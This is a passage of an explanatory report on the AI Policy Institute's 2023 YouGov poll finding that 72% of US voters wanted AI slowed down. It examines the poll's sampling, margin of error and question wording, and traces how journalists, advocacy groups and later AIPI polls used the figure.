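# The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll finding that 72% want to slow down AI, and how advocates used the figure

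## Who commissioned the poll and how it was carried out

On August 9, 2023, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a new American think tank and advocacy group, released its first opinion poll. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,001 US voters about artificial intelligence in July, and AIPI reported that 72% preferred slowing down its development while 8% preferred speeding it up. AIPI put the 72% figure in the first sentence of its launch press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Journalists and advocates took the figure from the release and used it in arguments about AI policy.

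AI had been in the news for most of the previous year. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of January 60% of Americans told Monmouth University pollsters they had heard of it or something similar, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated through 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The magazine Commonweal reported that more than a thousand researchers and entrepreneurs signed it, including Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. AIPI's questionnaire drew on both documents.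 YouGov asked voters about a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and whether they agreed with the May statement.

### What AIPI wanted from polling

Daniel Colson, AIPI's founder and executive director, previously co-founded Reserve, a financial services company for countries with high inflation. He now also runs the AI Policy Network, a separate lobbying nonprofit, according to AIPI's website.

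AIPI presented itself as an advocate, not a neutral pollster. Its launch release said the field lacked an organization to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI and to recommend legislation, and that AIPI would fill the gap. It said its core mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI". AIPI expected polling to establish it as an expert in lawmakers' eyes and so help it build relationships with them. It planned to use what it learned about public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

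The reasoning is that politicians want to please voters and a strong majority of voters wants AI slowed down, so politicians have an incentive to support slowdown policies once they learn of that majority. The argument is weakest on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A politician can safely go against 72% of voters on an issue that almost none of them votes on. AIPI conceded in the same release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", since the technology had so far had only moderate effects.

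That concession looks right for 2023. In AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of some 28 surveys, fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue, and people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The politics has since changed. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, described Anthropic's chief executive calling for a slower pace and the Trump administration rejecting the idea, and counted five national polls that year in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But those polls, like the July 2023 survey, measured which side people take, so they can't show by themselves that voters now rank AI higher.

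AIPI published a second batch of results from the same survey, on policy proposals, which it had announced for August 11. It repeated its point about salience almost word for word, but now wrote that politicians had an incentive to support "responsible AI policies" rather than "AI slowdown policies". AIPI gave no reason for the change, which may only reflect the second release's focus on proposals such as labeling AI-generated images and licensing developers.

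The sponsor's position was public in 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll*, which reported the results first, said that AIPI "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment", and AI Impacts described it as a "pro-caution advocacy organization". AIPI's stake in the issue is a good reason to read the questions and full results closely, but not to dismiss the numbers, especially since AIPI announced its aims in the press release.

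AIPI named no donor in either release. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $1,635,000 to AIPI, with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as the funder. In a fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, AIPI reported that grant along with gifts from individual donors, and set its 2026 base budget at $3.87 million. These later records do not establish who paid for the July 2023 survey.

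### How YouGov found its 1,001 voters

According to AIPI's three-sentence note on method, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters nationally from July 18 to 21, 2023, online and in English, with a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* added that these were registered voters. YouGov explains how it draws a national sample from its website's members only in general accounts of its method.

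YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take online surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company recruits through advertising and partner websites and pays members in points that they can eventually exchange for small sums. Members can take a survey only if YouGov invites them. In a probability sample, pollsters select people at random from something like a list of all household addresses. YouGov's panel differs because nobody knows what chance a given American had of ending up in it.

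To make up for the missing randomness, YouGov matches and then weights. YouGov (2024) describes the standard procedure roughly as follows:

1. YouGov draws a random "target sample" from a large file that represents the population. The file combines the Census Bureau's American Community Survey with data on voter registration and past votes.
2. For each person in the target sample, a computer looks for the most similar available panelist. It measures the distance between the two on each characteristic, multiplies each distance by the importance of that characteristic, and adds up the results. The panelist with the smallest total is the match.
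3. YouGov weights the matched respondents so that, taken together, they resemble the file. Someone from a group with too few respondents counts for a little more than one person, and someone from an overrepresented group for a little less. YouGov trims very large weights so that no single respondent counts for too much.

If the target sample contains a 52-year-old woman with a college degree who voted in 2020, YouGov finds a panelist of about the same age, education and voting history instead of contacting her. It then uses that panelist's opinion of AI in place of hers.

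Whether this works depends mostly on whether people who join survey panels would, on average, answer the same way as people who don't join but share all the matching characteristics, an assumption statisticians call ignorability. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many characteristics. Gallup, which also uses opt-in samples, is more doubtful. It points out that people who fill in many surveys a month for small rewards may think differently from others of the same age, sex and race, and that research has consistently found probability samples more accurate.

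AI is a slightly awkward subject for YouGov's panel, because every panelist has some experience with computers. YouGov itself gives computer use as an example of a characteristic on which it could never match people. Americans who stay offline might well see AI differently, but YouGov puts internet access at over 95%, so they could not change a national figure much.

A Monmouth telephone poll from January 2023 provides a rough check on YouGov's panel. It asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favor. In AIPI's July 2023 survey, 56% of voters supported a federal agency for AI. The wording and populations differed, but the similar results are some reassurance that the panel was not wildly unusual. Opposition was 41% in Monmouth's poll but 14% in AIPI's, where 30% were unsure. That difference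 probably has more to do with how easily people could decline to take a side than with who they were.

### What the sponsor decides and what the pollster decides

In commissioned polling, the client usually chooses the subject and the population and makes the final decision on the questions. The pollster usually supplies the respondents, advises on wording, removes careless or fraudulent answers and weights the results. In a poll for AJP-Action, another advocacy group, YouGov (2024) invited only registered voters in five states who identified as Democrats or independents, and the client presumably chose that population. AIPI did not state in either release who drafted the questions for the July 2023 survey.

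Clients also decide whether and how to publish. A group could in principle commission several polls and release only the one it liked, or release only the questions with results it liked. The usual protection against picking questions is to publish the toplines, which give the exact wording of each question and the overall percentage for each answer, and the crosstabs, which break down the same results by group, such as party, age or education. AIPI linked to both from its releases.

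Toplines help resolve a small inconsistency in AIPI's launch release, which gave the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event as 83% in the headline paragraph and 86% further down. In AI Impacts' item-by-item listing, 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which adds up to 86%, confirming the second figure. More than a third of that 86% chose the mildest of the three answers.

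### What the margin of error covers

If YouGov had drawn another 1,001 voters by the same method, the percentages would have come out a little different. The margin of error expresses how large such chance differences are likely to be. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and pollsters normally report that one. With n = 1,001 it comes to ±3.1 points.

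AIPI reported a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points, which corresponds to a simple random sample of about 880 people. The actual sample was larger. Weighting is the usual reason for such a gap, because counting some respondents more than others reduces a sample's precision. The reduction was small by YouGov's standards. YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023), with fieldwork that overlapped AIPI's, and *AI Technologies* (2023), from the following month, both lost more precision. So did a survey that AIPI conducted through web panels on May 3 of a later year.

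| Survey | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin | Random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | 1,001 | ±3.1 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| YouGov, *AI and Jobs* | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.7 | about 1,320 |
| YouGov, *AI Technologies* | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±3.6 | about 740 |
| AIPI, May 3 | 1,053 | ±3.0 | ±4.9 | about 400 |

A margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points puts the 72% figure between about 69% and 75%. Some survey researchers would dispute that range, because the formula assumes random selection and an opt-in panel is not randomly selected. At the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Langer (2026) quoted the association's own judgment that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Yet AAPOR (2016) has also issued guidance on stating the precision of such samples, and it lists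 the simple random formula as one of four common approaches. The ±3.3 is best read as conditional on YouGov's matching and weighting having worked, with the true uncertainty larger by an unknown amount. This hardly matters for a result of 72%, since even a margin three times as wide would leave a clear majority.

The margin of error matters more in the results for subgroups, where the samples are smaller. If a third of the respondents were Democrats, the margin for Democrats would be at least ±5.4 points. AIPI reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, but a three-point gap between groups that size could easily be chance. AIPI itself presented the two numbers as a sign of agreement between the parties.

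The margin of error covers only sampling error. YouGov warns that every survey is also subject to other errors, and mentions question wording first. If YouGov had interviewed every registered voter, the margin would have been zero, but the effect of the wording would have been just as large.

Two effects of this kind come up often in polls about AI. One depends on whether the question has a middle option, such as "continue at the current pace". Without one, people who are content with things as they are must pick a side or say they don't know. When YouGov asked the voters in AIPI's poll whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 16% chose a third option, neutral.

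The other is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. Gallup has found that people in opt-in samples are more likely than those in probability samples to answer yes or agree. AIPI asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 82% agreed while 13% disagreed. Acquiescence could hardly account for a lead that large, but it may have added some points. Questions that ask people to choose between two opposing statements are less prone to this problem.

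## What the questions asked and where the 72% came from

The 72% figure comes from a question in which voters chose between two opposing statements, so people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given probably had little effect on it. According to AI Impacts, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% chose "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence". AIPI's launch release gave 8% for the second statement.

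AI Impacts lists 24 items from the July 2023 survey, quoting some and paraphrasing others. The wording and percentages here come from that list, not from AIPI's own topline results, so any errors AI Impacts made in copying would appear here too.

### Four questions about speed

Four of the 24 items asked, in some form, whether AI should slow down. The table's last column leaves out respondents who took neither side.

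| Question | For slowing | Against | Neither | For slowing, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development" (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% | 10% | 91% |
| Slow down "development and deployment" or "more quickly develop and deploy" | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Agree or disagree that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% | 12% | 70% |
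| Support or oppose "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% | 66% |

Support for slowing AI is 33 points lower in the bottom row than in the top row. If YouGov asked everyone all four questions, as is usual, the same people gave all these answers, and the differences come from the questions.

"Go slowly and deliberately" is the easiest of the four to accept. "Deliberately" means with care, which almost everyone favors. A voter who is happy with today's pace could choose this answer without wanting anything to change, because the only alternative is to speed up. AI Impacts lists no middle option for any of the four questions, though the "neither" column could include one.

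Respondents also read brief arguments before answering that question. AI Impacts does not reproduce them, but the toplines of a May 3 AIPI survey from a later year give an idea of the style. Before asking whether companies should make powerful AI models public for anyone to use and alter, the pollster explained that supporters think this would spread the benefits of AI widely, while opponents fear that bad actors could build biological weapons. If the 2023 arguments were similar, they could have moved some people toward caution, because the threat of biological weapons is much more vivid than the promise of shared benefits. AI Impacts lists no version of the question without the arguments, so the size of any effect is unknown.

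The question behind the 72% figure is plainer. AI Impacts does not mark it as following any arguments, and the natural reading of "slow down" is to go slower than the present speed. But the statement covers deployment as well as development, so a voter who dislikes chatbots in schools could choose it without any opinion on what happens in research labs. Also, 77% of respondents expected AI to progress faster over the next two years, and only 6% expected slower progress. People who expect faster progress might use "slow down" to mean only that AI shouldn't speed up any further.

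Agreeing that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" is a bigger commitment than choosing to slow down, although the statement combines two quite different outcomes. People tend to agree with statements in agree-or-disagree questions, which should have raised support, but support was 10 points lower than for slowing down. Only 12% chose to develop AI more quickly, while 26% disagreed with this statement, so at least 14% of voters opposed stopping or significantly slowing AI without choosing faster development. Some of them may have wanted a slight slowdown, and others may have been content with the current pace.

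The pause question is the only one of the four about a specific government measure. Supporting it means accepting a complete halt enforced by law, and the wording that AI Impacts quotes sets no time limit. But the halt would apply only to advanced research, so products already on the market would be unaffected. About a quarter of voters took neither side. AIPI's second release, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, reported this result fairly, as "about half" in favor and one-quarter opposed, with Republicans in favor by two to one, though it left out the word "advanced" and described a pause on "AI research".

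At least 23% of voters wanted AI slowed but did not support a pause, since 72% chose "slow down" and 49% supported the pause. That is about a third of those who chose "slow down", and the real share is probably higher, because it is unlikely that every supporter of the pause also chose "slow down". Similarly, 62% of voters were concerned about AI, so at least 10% chose "slow down" while feeling neutral, excited or unsure.

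AI Impacts found that surveys by different organizations often got different answers to similar questions, in ways that suggest small changes in phrasing or context matter. In AIPI's later survey, support for slowing AI differed by 33 points between two questions. When asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, 83% answered slower and 17% faster, leaving no room for "don't know". On the other question, 50% agreed that it would be good if progress was stopped or significantly slowed, and 33% disagreed.

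### Where the 8% came from

In AI Impacts' list, the 8% appears opposite the 82% who wanted to "go slowly and deliberately". No item pairs it with 72%.

News outlets reported both 72% and 82% on launch day. Axios reported 72% to 8%, and The Hill reported 72% with no opposing share. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave 82% to 8%. Later that year, Humanist Perspectives' *AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023) cited AIPI as the source of 82% to 8%. One later write-up gives both 72% to 8% and, for a more detailed form of the question, 72% to 15%. In AI Impacts' list, 15% appears only as the share of voters who preferred no regulation of AI.

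One possible explanation is that AIPI combined figures from two questions. The wording of its launch release gives this some support. According to the subheading, 72% want to slow down AI "development and usage", which is close to "development and deployment", the wording of the question that produced the 72%. Further down, AIPI compares the 72% with the 8% who prefer "speeding development up", which is close to "We should speed up development", the statement that 8% chose in the other question. Someone condensing a long set of toplines into a few bullet points could easily combine the figures by accident, or could have treated the two questions as versions of the same one.

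The other explanation is that AIPI corrected a misprint. On this account, the release first had 82% to 8%, the Washington Examiner copied those figures, and AIPI then changed the 82 to 72. The two versions differ by a single digit, and the Examiner published on the day of the launch.

There are some difficulties with the misprint story:

- 82% to 8% is a real result, if AI Impacts copied it correctly, so there was no wrong number to fix. The questionable part was describing "go slowly and deliberately" as "slowing down".
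- If AIPI had wanted to switch to the question with 72% on one side, it should also have changed the 8% to 12%.
- AIPI's home page still had 82% to 8% in November 2026. Humanist Perspectives' quotation matches the home page word for word and differs from the launch release, so the 82% was probably on AIPI's website in 2023 too. An organization correcting a mistake would normally correct it there as well.

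The Examiner may not have taken its figures from the release. It reported that 7% of voters thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and that 13% trusted technology executives, and neither number is in the release. Its reporter had presumably seen fuller results and could have taken the 82% and 8% figures from them.

A misprint is still possible. AIPI could have changed the release without checking its home page, and AI Impacts could have written 12% where the toplines had 8%. The toplines would show which figure is correct, but the press reports and AIPI's own summaries do not.

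Supporters of slowing outnumber opponents in every version, by 72% to 15%, 72% to 12%, 72% to 8% or 82% to 8%, which is a range of about five to one to ten to one. The versions differ more in what people supported, because the 82% favored going slowly and deliberately, after hearing arguments. AIPI led its launch release with the 72%, from the more direct question. On its home page it used the 82% and described it as a preference for "slowing down the development of AI", which is not quite what respondents were asked about.

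### How AIPI added answers together

As far as AI Impacts' list shows, the 72% is the share for a single answer. Several of the other headline numbers are sums.

The 86% who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event would be 53% without the voters who answered "somewhat likely". AI Impacts lists only one answer below that, "not at all", which 7% chose. Voters who thought a catastrophe was possible but unlikely, with perhaps a one in twenty chance, therefore had no answer that fit, and some of them were probably counted in the 86%. AIPI's summary is still defensible, because AIPI wrote only that voters believe AI "could" cause a catastrophe, and someone who sees a small chance does believe that.

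AIPI also combined answers to find that 76% believe AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, but the question was about how concerned people were. Of all respondents, 24% were extremely concerned about such a threat, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, while 18% were not concerned at all. The two strongest answers add up to 43%. Inferring belief from concern is a small step, since people are rarely concerned about things they consider impossible. It could even produce an undercount, as some of the 18% may think the threat is real but too remote to worry about. But a reader of the release would have no reason to guess that the largest group in the 76% was only "somewhat concerned".

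The 62% whom AIPI called "primarily concerned" is also a sum. Axios and The Hill reported that it combines people who were "mostly" concerned with people who were "somewhat" concerned, but neither outlet gave the split. In AIPI's later survey, 58% were concerned, and more people chose the milder answer (32%) than the stronger one (26%). "Primarily" sounds closer to "mostly" than to "somewhat", but the later survey asked whether people were *more* excited or *more* concerned. If YouGov used the same wording in 2023, "primarily" reasonably describes everyone on the concerned side.

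Pollsters commonly add answers up like this, and the toplines of the later survey print the totals under the individual answers. Rounding can make a total differ slightly from the sum of the printed answers. In that survey, 37% agreed strongly and 37% agreed somewhat that technology executives can't be trusted to self-regulate, but the printed total is 73%. Rounding can't explain the launch release's other figure for the catastrophe question, 83%. No combination of the answers in AI Impacts' list produces it, and because each rounded percentage is off by at most half a point, a sum of three can be off by at most 1.5 points. AIPI's home page also has 83%, and TIME later repeated it together with the 82% for slowing down.

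### The rest of the questionnaire

Sixteen more items had two opposing answers or groups of answers. Respondents read brief arguments before ten of them.

| Item | Result | Brief arguments first? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology executives can't be trusted to self-regulate | 82% agree, 13% disagree | No |
| AI progress over the next two years | 77% faster, 6% slower | No |
| Require proof in AI-generated images that a computer made them | 76% support, 9% oppose | Yes |
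| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agree, 11% disagree | No |
| Require advanced models to demonstrate safety before release | 65% support, 11% oppose | Yes |
| Require licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits | 64% support, 13% oppose | Yes |
| AI's effect on people's intelligence | 62% dumber, 17% smarter | Yes |
| International regulation of military AI | 60% support, 17% oppose | Yes |
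| AI's effect on meaning in our lives | 60% undermine, 19% enhance | Yes |
| Thorough regulation or none | 58% thorough, 15% none | Yes |
| Government regulation or industry self-regulation | 57% government, 18% industry | Yes |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | 56% support, 14% oppose | No |
| Regulate the supply chain for specialized chips | 56% support, 18% oppose | Yes |
| "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" | 55% agree, 39% disagree | No |
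| Arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI | 54% within five years, 24% later | No |
| International or national regulation | 41% international, 24% national | Yes |

Results on the questions that followed brief arguments range from 41% to 76%, so the arguments did not guarantee a large majority. The question on licenses is weak for a different reason. It combined three requirements, so a voter who liked audits but disliked licenses had to give one answer to all three.

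AIPI left several of these results out of its two releases, as any press release must. It also left out the item on whether it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, even though 62% agreed and AIPI wanted politicians to support slowdown policies. That result was available in the toplines AIPI linked to. AIPI also understated at least one result, describing support for a federal agency as "more than 3:1" when 56% to 14% is four to one.

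None of the 24 items asked people why they wanted AI to slow down. The closest item was a list of seven possible risks, on which the top concern, at 81%, was "AI being used to hack your personal data". AIPI's stated focus was preventing catastrophes and extinction, but many of the voters who chose "slow down" may have been thinking of data theft.

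## How the figure spread through news, opinion writing and policy argument

AIPI shared the July 2023 survey with Axios before other outlets. Axios's headline was about Americans distrusting "AI giants", and its story opened with support in both parties for federal regulation. The 72% figure came further down, in a list of details, next to the 8% who wanted to speed AI up. Axios named AIPI and YouGov and gave the sample size and dates. It also cautioned that support for regulation doesn't mean people trust politicians to get the rules right, citing a KPMG study that had put confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI at only 49%.

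The Hill left out the 8%. It described AIPI as a think tank that measures public opinion and provides expertise but, unlike Axios, did not mention that the group prefers caution. The Washington Examiner used the 82% from the other question about speed and called AIPI an "AI-focused think tank".

None of the three outlets quoted the poll question, which was about slowing "the development and deployment" of AI. AIPI had already shortened this to "the development of AI" in its list of findings, and the outlets repeated the shorter version. Without the word "deployment", the figure reads more like an opinion about what AI labs should do.

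### From voters to Americans

YouGov surveyed registered voters. Axios and The Hill both put "Americans" in their headlines but wrote about voters when they reported the 72%. A day later, Tech Newsday's *Americans worried about AI risks* (2023) attributed the preference to "72% of Americans". DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) began with a majority of "US adults" and switched to voters a few paragraphs later. It also described the opinion of the same 72% more mildly as it went on, saying first that they wanted to "slam the brakes" on AI and later that they "lean towards" slower development.

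The switch from voters to adults probably made little difference to the number, though a survey of all adults might have found slightly less support for slowing down AI. Registered voters are on average older than other adults, and older people worry more about AI. In a June 2026 AIPI survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Like the journalists, AIPI did not always distinguish voters from adults. *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*, which AIPI published in December 2023, describes the same 1,222 respondents as "U.S. adults" in one place and "voters" in another.

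Descriptions of the sponsor matter more, because they affect how closely readers check the rest. The trade site Voicebot, in *Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation* (2023), called AIPI "a nonpartisan think tank launched to study AI governance". AIPI had used the word "nonpartisan" for the information it would give lawmakers. The word means only that a group doesn't side with a political party, but a reader who had never heard of AIPI could easily think it had no position on AI.

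### Sigal Samuel's argument in Vox

In August 2023 the journalist Sigal Samuel used the poll in a Vox article about what ordinary Americans, as opposed to AI companies, want from AI. A reworded copy, Vocal's *Popular assessment on AI. Most Americans want slow down*, swaps so many words for synonyms that it can't show whether Samuel wrote "voters" or "Americans", but the argument is still easy to follow:

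1. Samuel had made the case for slowing down AI five months earlier, when this was not a mainstream position.
2. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had argued against slowing down, Smith because China might get ahead.
3. The public disagrees with them, by 72% to 8%.
4. Policymakers should know that their constituents want this, and it could encourage them to adopt more cautious policies.

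Samuel described the respondents in more detail than the launch-day stories had. Forty-two percent sided with Donald Trump and 47% with Joe Biden. The sample was 73% white, 12% Black and 7% Hispanic, and most respondents had no college degree. Samuel acknowledged that the racial mix was not fully representative.

The fourth step is the one AIPI hoped people would take, but for a different reason. AIPI wanted to prevent catastrophes, while Samuel's example of harm was disinformation that could influence elections. The article also covered a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of large technology companies. In the part reprinted as AI Now Institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI*, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, objected to OpenAI's habit of asking for rules only on very advanced models, because such rules would leave out everything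 already on sale. AIPI was mainly interested in the next, more powerful models, but a general preference for slowing down could support both agendas.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the poll's results "appear to show a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Both Samuel and DailyAI quoted him, though DailyAI wrongly called him Anthropic's chief executive. DailyAI's article has the same remarks from Altman, Smith, Clark and West as Samuel's, so DailyAI may well have taken them from Vox instead of starting from the poll.

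### Advocacy groups and researchers

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, includes the poll in its *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*. The entry reads "US citizens, YouGov" and gives 72% to 8%. It omits AIPI's name, so the poll looks like YouGov's own. There is no sign that PauseAI meant to hide the sponsor, since it credits another poll on the same page to AIPI. But a reader deciding how much to trust the number would want to know that an advocacy group commissioned it. For its central demand, PauseAI cites a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 50% supported a pause and 25% opposed one. AIPI's pause question had produced almost the same result, 49% to 25%.

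The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes toward AI and other nonhuman minds, used the figure to support its own survey findings. Its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. It cited AIPI's 72% alongside these results and concluded that there was "clear evidence" of public support for slowing AI. The largest group in each survey thought AI development was too fast or wanted to slow it down, but AIPI's figure was 23 points higher. One likely reason is that the Sentience Institute let people say the pace was fine.

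The citation aimed most directly at lawmakers came almost three years after the poll, in the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Public Citizen warns that any lawmaker who sides with the industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". The memo links to The Hill for the 72% and, like The Hill, doesn't give the opposing share. Public Citizen also wrote that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The 72% alone can't support that claim, because people can want something to go slower without opposing it, but it is only one of many results in the memo.

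| Source | How it described the people who wanted to slow down | Opposing share | Named AIPI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Voters | 8% | Yes |
| The Hill | Voters | None | Yes |
| Tech Newsday | Americans | 8% | Yes |
| DailyAI | US adults, then voters | 8% | Yes |
| PauseAI | US citizens | 8% | No |
| Sentience Institute | Americans | 8%, or 15% in a more detailed version | Yes |
| Public Citizen | Voters | None | Yes |

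### No sign of the figure in testimony

Searches found no congressional testimony that cites the 72% figure and no op-eds by AIPI staff that use it. Lawmakers may still have heard the number through letters to their offices or private briefings, which often leave no public record.

The Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings with outside experts in late 2023, were an obvious opportunity to cite the poll. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a pause, submitted a statement to the forum on innovation that October. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) asked for licensing, audits and a new federal authority, but cited no poll. Tegmark relied instead on the number of people who had signed the open letter, warnings from AI executives, and the history of nuclear power, where he said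 weak oversight led to an accident that stalled the industry for decades.

Senator Chuck Schumer's office published the statements from a later forum on AI's risks as *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The 15 outside participants came from universities, companies and nonprofits, but none was from AIPI.

### How AIPI repeated the method

AIPI had called the July 2023 survey the first of many. The second, also conducted with YouGov, came a month later. Its release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, again gave a few large percentages and a message for policymakers and companies, whom Colson told to "pay close attention to the decisive signals voters are sending". On the lead question, 47% opposed making powerful models public for anyone to use and 23% were in favor. That is two to one, as AIPI wrote, but 30% took neither side. AIPI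 also explained that it had simplified the wording, with some loss of precision, because most people wouldn't know what a model's "weights" are (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves).

By December AIPI was polling on current news, surveying 1,222 people in a single day about the European Union's AI Act, fake pornographic images and a scandal over AI-written articles in Sports Illustrated. After reading about what the EU law would do, respondents supported it by 48% to 13%, which AIPI reported as nearly four to one. Few Americans are likely to have had a settled opinion on European legislation, so this result is better understood as a reaction to the description they read.

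The next month's poll concerned politicians' electoral interests. *New Poll: Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* reported that about three-quarters of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI. This is weak evidence against the worry that AI matters too little to affect elections, because voters were choosing only between two approaches to AI, while real candidates also differ on party, taxes and abortion.

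In June 2024 AIPI polled voters on the argument that America must race China on AI, and gave TIME the results as an exclusive. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. Half of voters wanted the US to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted the US to build one as fast as possible. Colson told TIME that voters did not see stopping AI as an option and wanted a "third path" of development with guardrails. This message was softer than the one at AIPI's launch, when the group wrote that politicians had an incentive to support "AI slowdown policies". TIME also cited the 2023 survey, but used the 82% figure rather than the 72%. It added that people wanted to slow down to account for the risk of a catastrophe, though the statement they had chosen did not mention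 that reason.

AIPI's many polls gave other advocates plenty to cite. Five of the 24 entries in Public Citizen's memo are AIPI polls, more than from any other sponsor. In one, a January 2025 poll for the newsletter Transformer, 73% supported mandatory safety measures and government approval before companies release advanced models.

In 2026 AIPI focused its polling more on elections and pending legislation. In January it surveyed 2,830 likely voters in battleground House districts, and it also reported that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned than excited about AI. The release, *New Polling: Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the lobbying group that Colson also runs, as saying that voters "want lawmakers to act".

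The June 2026 survey was AIPI's most careful attempt to show that its results don't depend on wording. AIPI reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. It also set three policies against each other in pairs:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory safety standards beat a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.
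- The same ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

AIPI published all three results, although it could have published only the last and announced that 63% of voters want a ban. It concluded that these voters were rejecting unregulated AI more than calling for prohibition. The same reasoning applies to the 72% figure, since the only other option in the 2023 poll was to develop AI more quickly.

Parts of the survey are less balanced than AIPI's description of it. AIPI wrote that its central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument. But in the exact wording published in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), the question that produced the 78% to 8% result mentions that mandatory standards would prevent bioweapons, but not that they could add costs or slow innovation. Other questions include opponents' arguments. After reading that a formal safety review could create red tape and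 slow innovation, 65% still supported one and 19% opposed it. None of the 35 questions asked whether AI should slow down.

### Whether polls change lawmakers' votes

AIPI's strategy depends on lawmakers acting on what they learn about public opinion, and two field experiments give different impressions of how likely that is. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Because the selection was random, the information itself probably caused the difference.

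In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% did so, despite repeated efforts to reach them, and those who looked were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

The New Mexico legislators had a specific vote coming up and got a number for their own district. The July 2023 survey wasn't tied to a specific vote and had no district results. With 1,001 respondents nationwide, it reached on average about two voters per congressional district, so a House member could reply that voters in their district were different. AIPI's battleground polls and its questions on named bills come closer to the New Mexico conditions. Giving results to Axios and TIME might also reach legislators who never open the dashboard,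 but neither experiment tested the effect of news coverage.

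## Whether the figure was overinterpreted

Hardly anyone seems to have criticized the July 2023 survey by name. The published criticism mostly concerns AIPI's later polls or AI polling in general, and not all of it applies to the question behind the 72% figure. Polls that asked about the pace of AI using different wording provide more useful evidence.

### What changes with a middle option

A March 2023 poll by the consultancy Public First included a middle option. According to AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. Supporters of slowing still outnumbered supporters of acceleration by three to one, but were not the largest group.

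Adding the first two groups together makes Public First's results look surprisingly like AIPI's.

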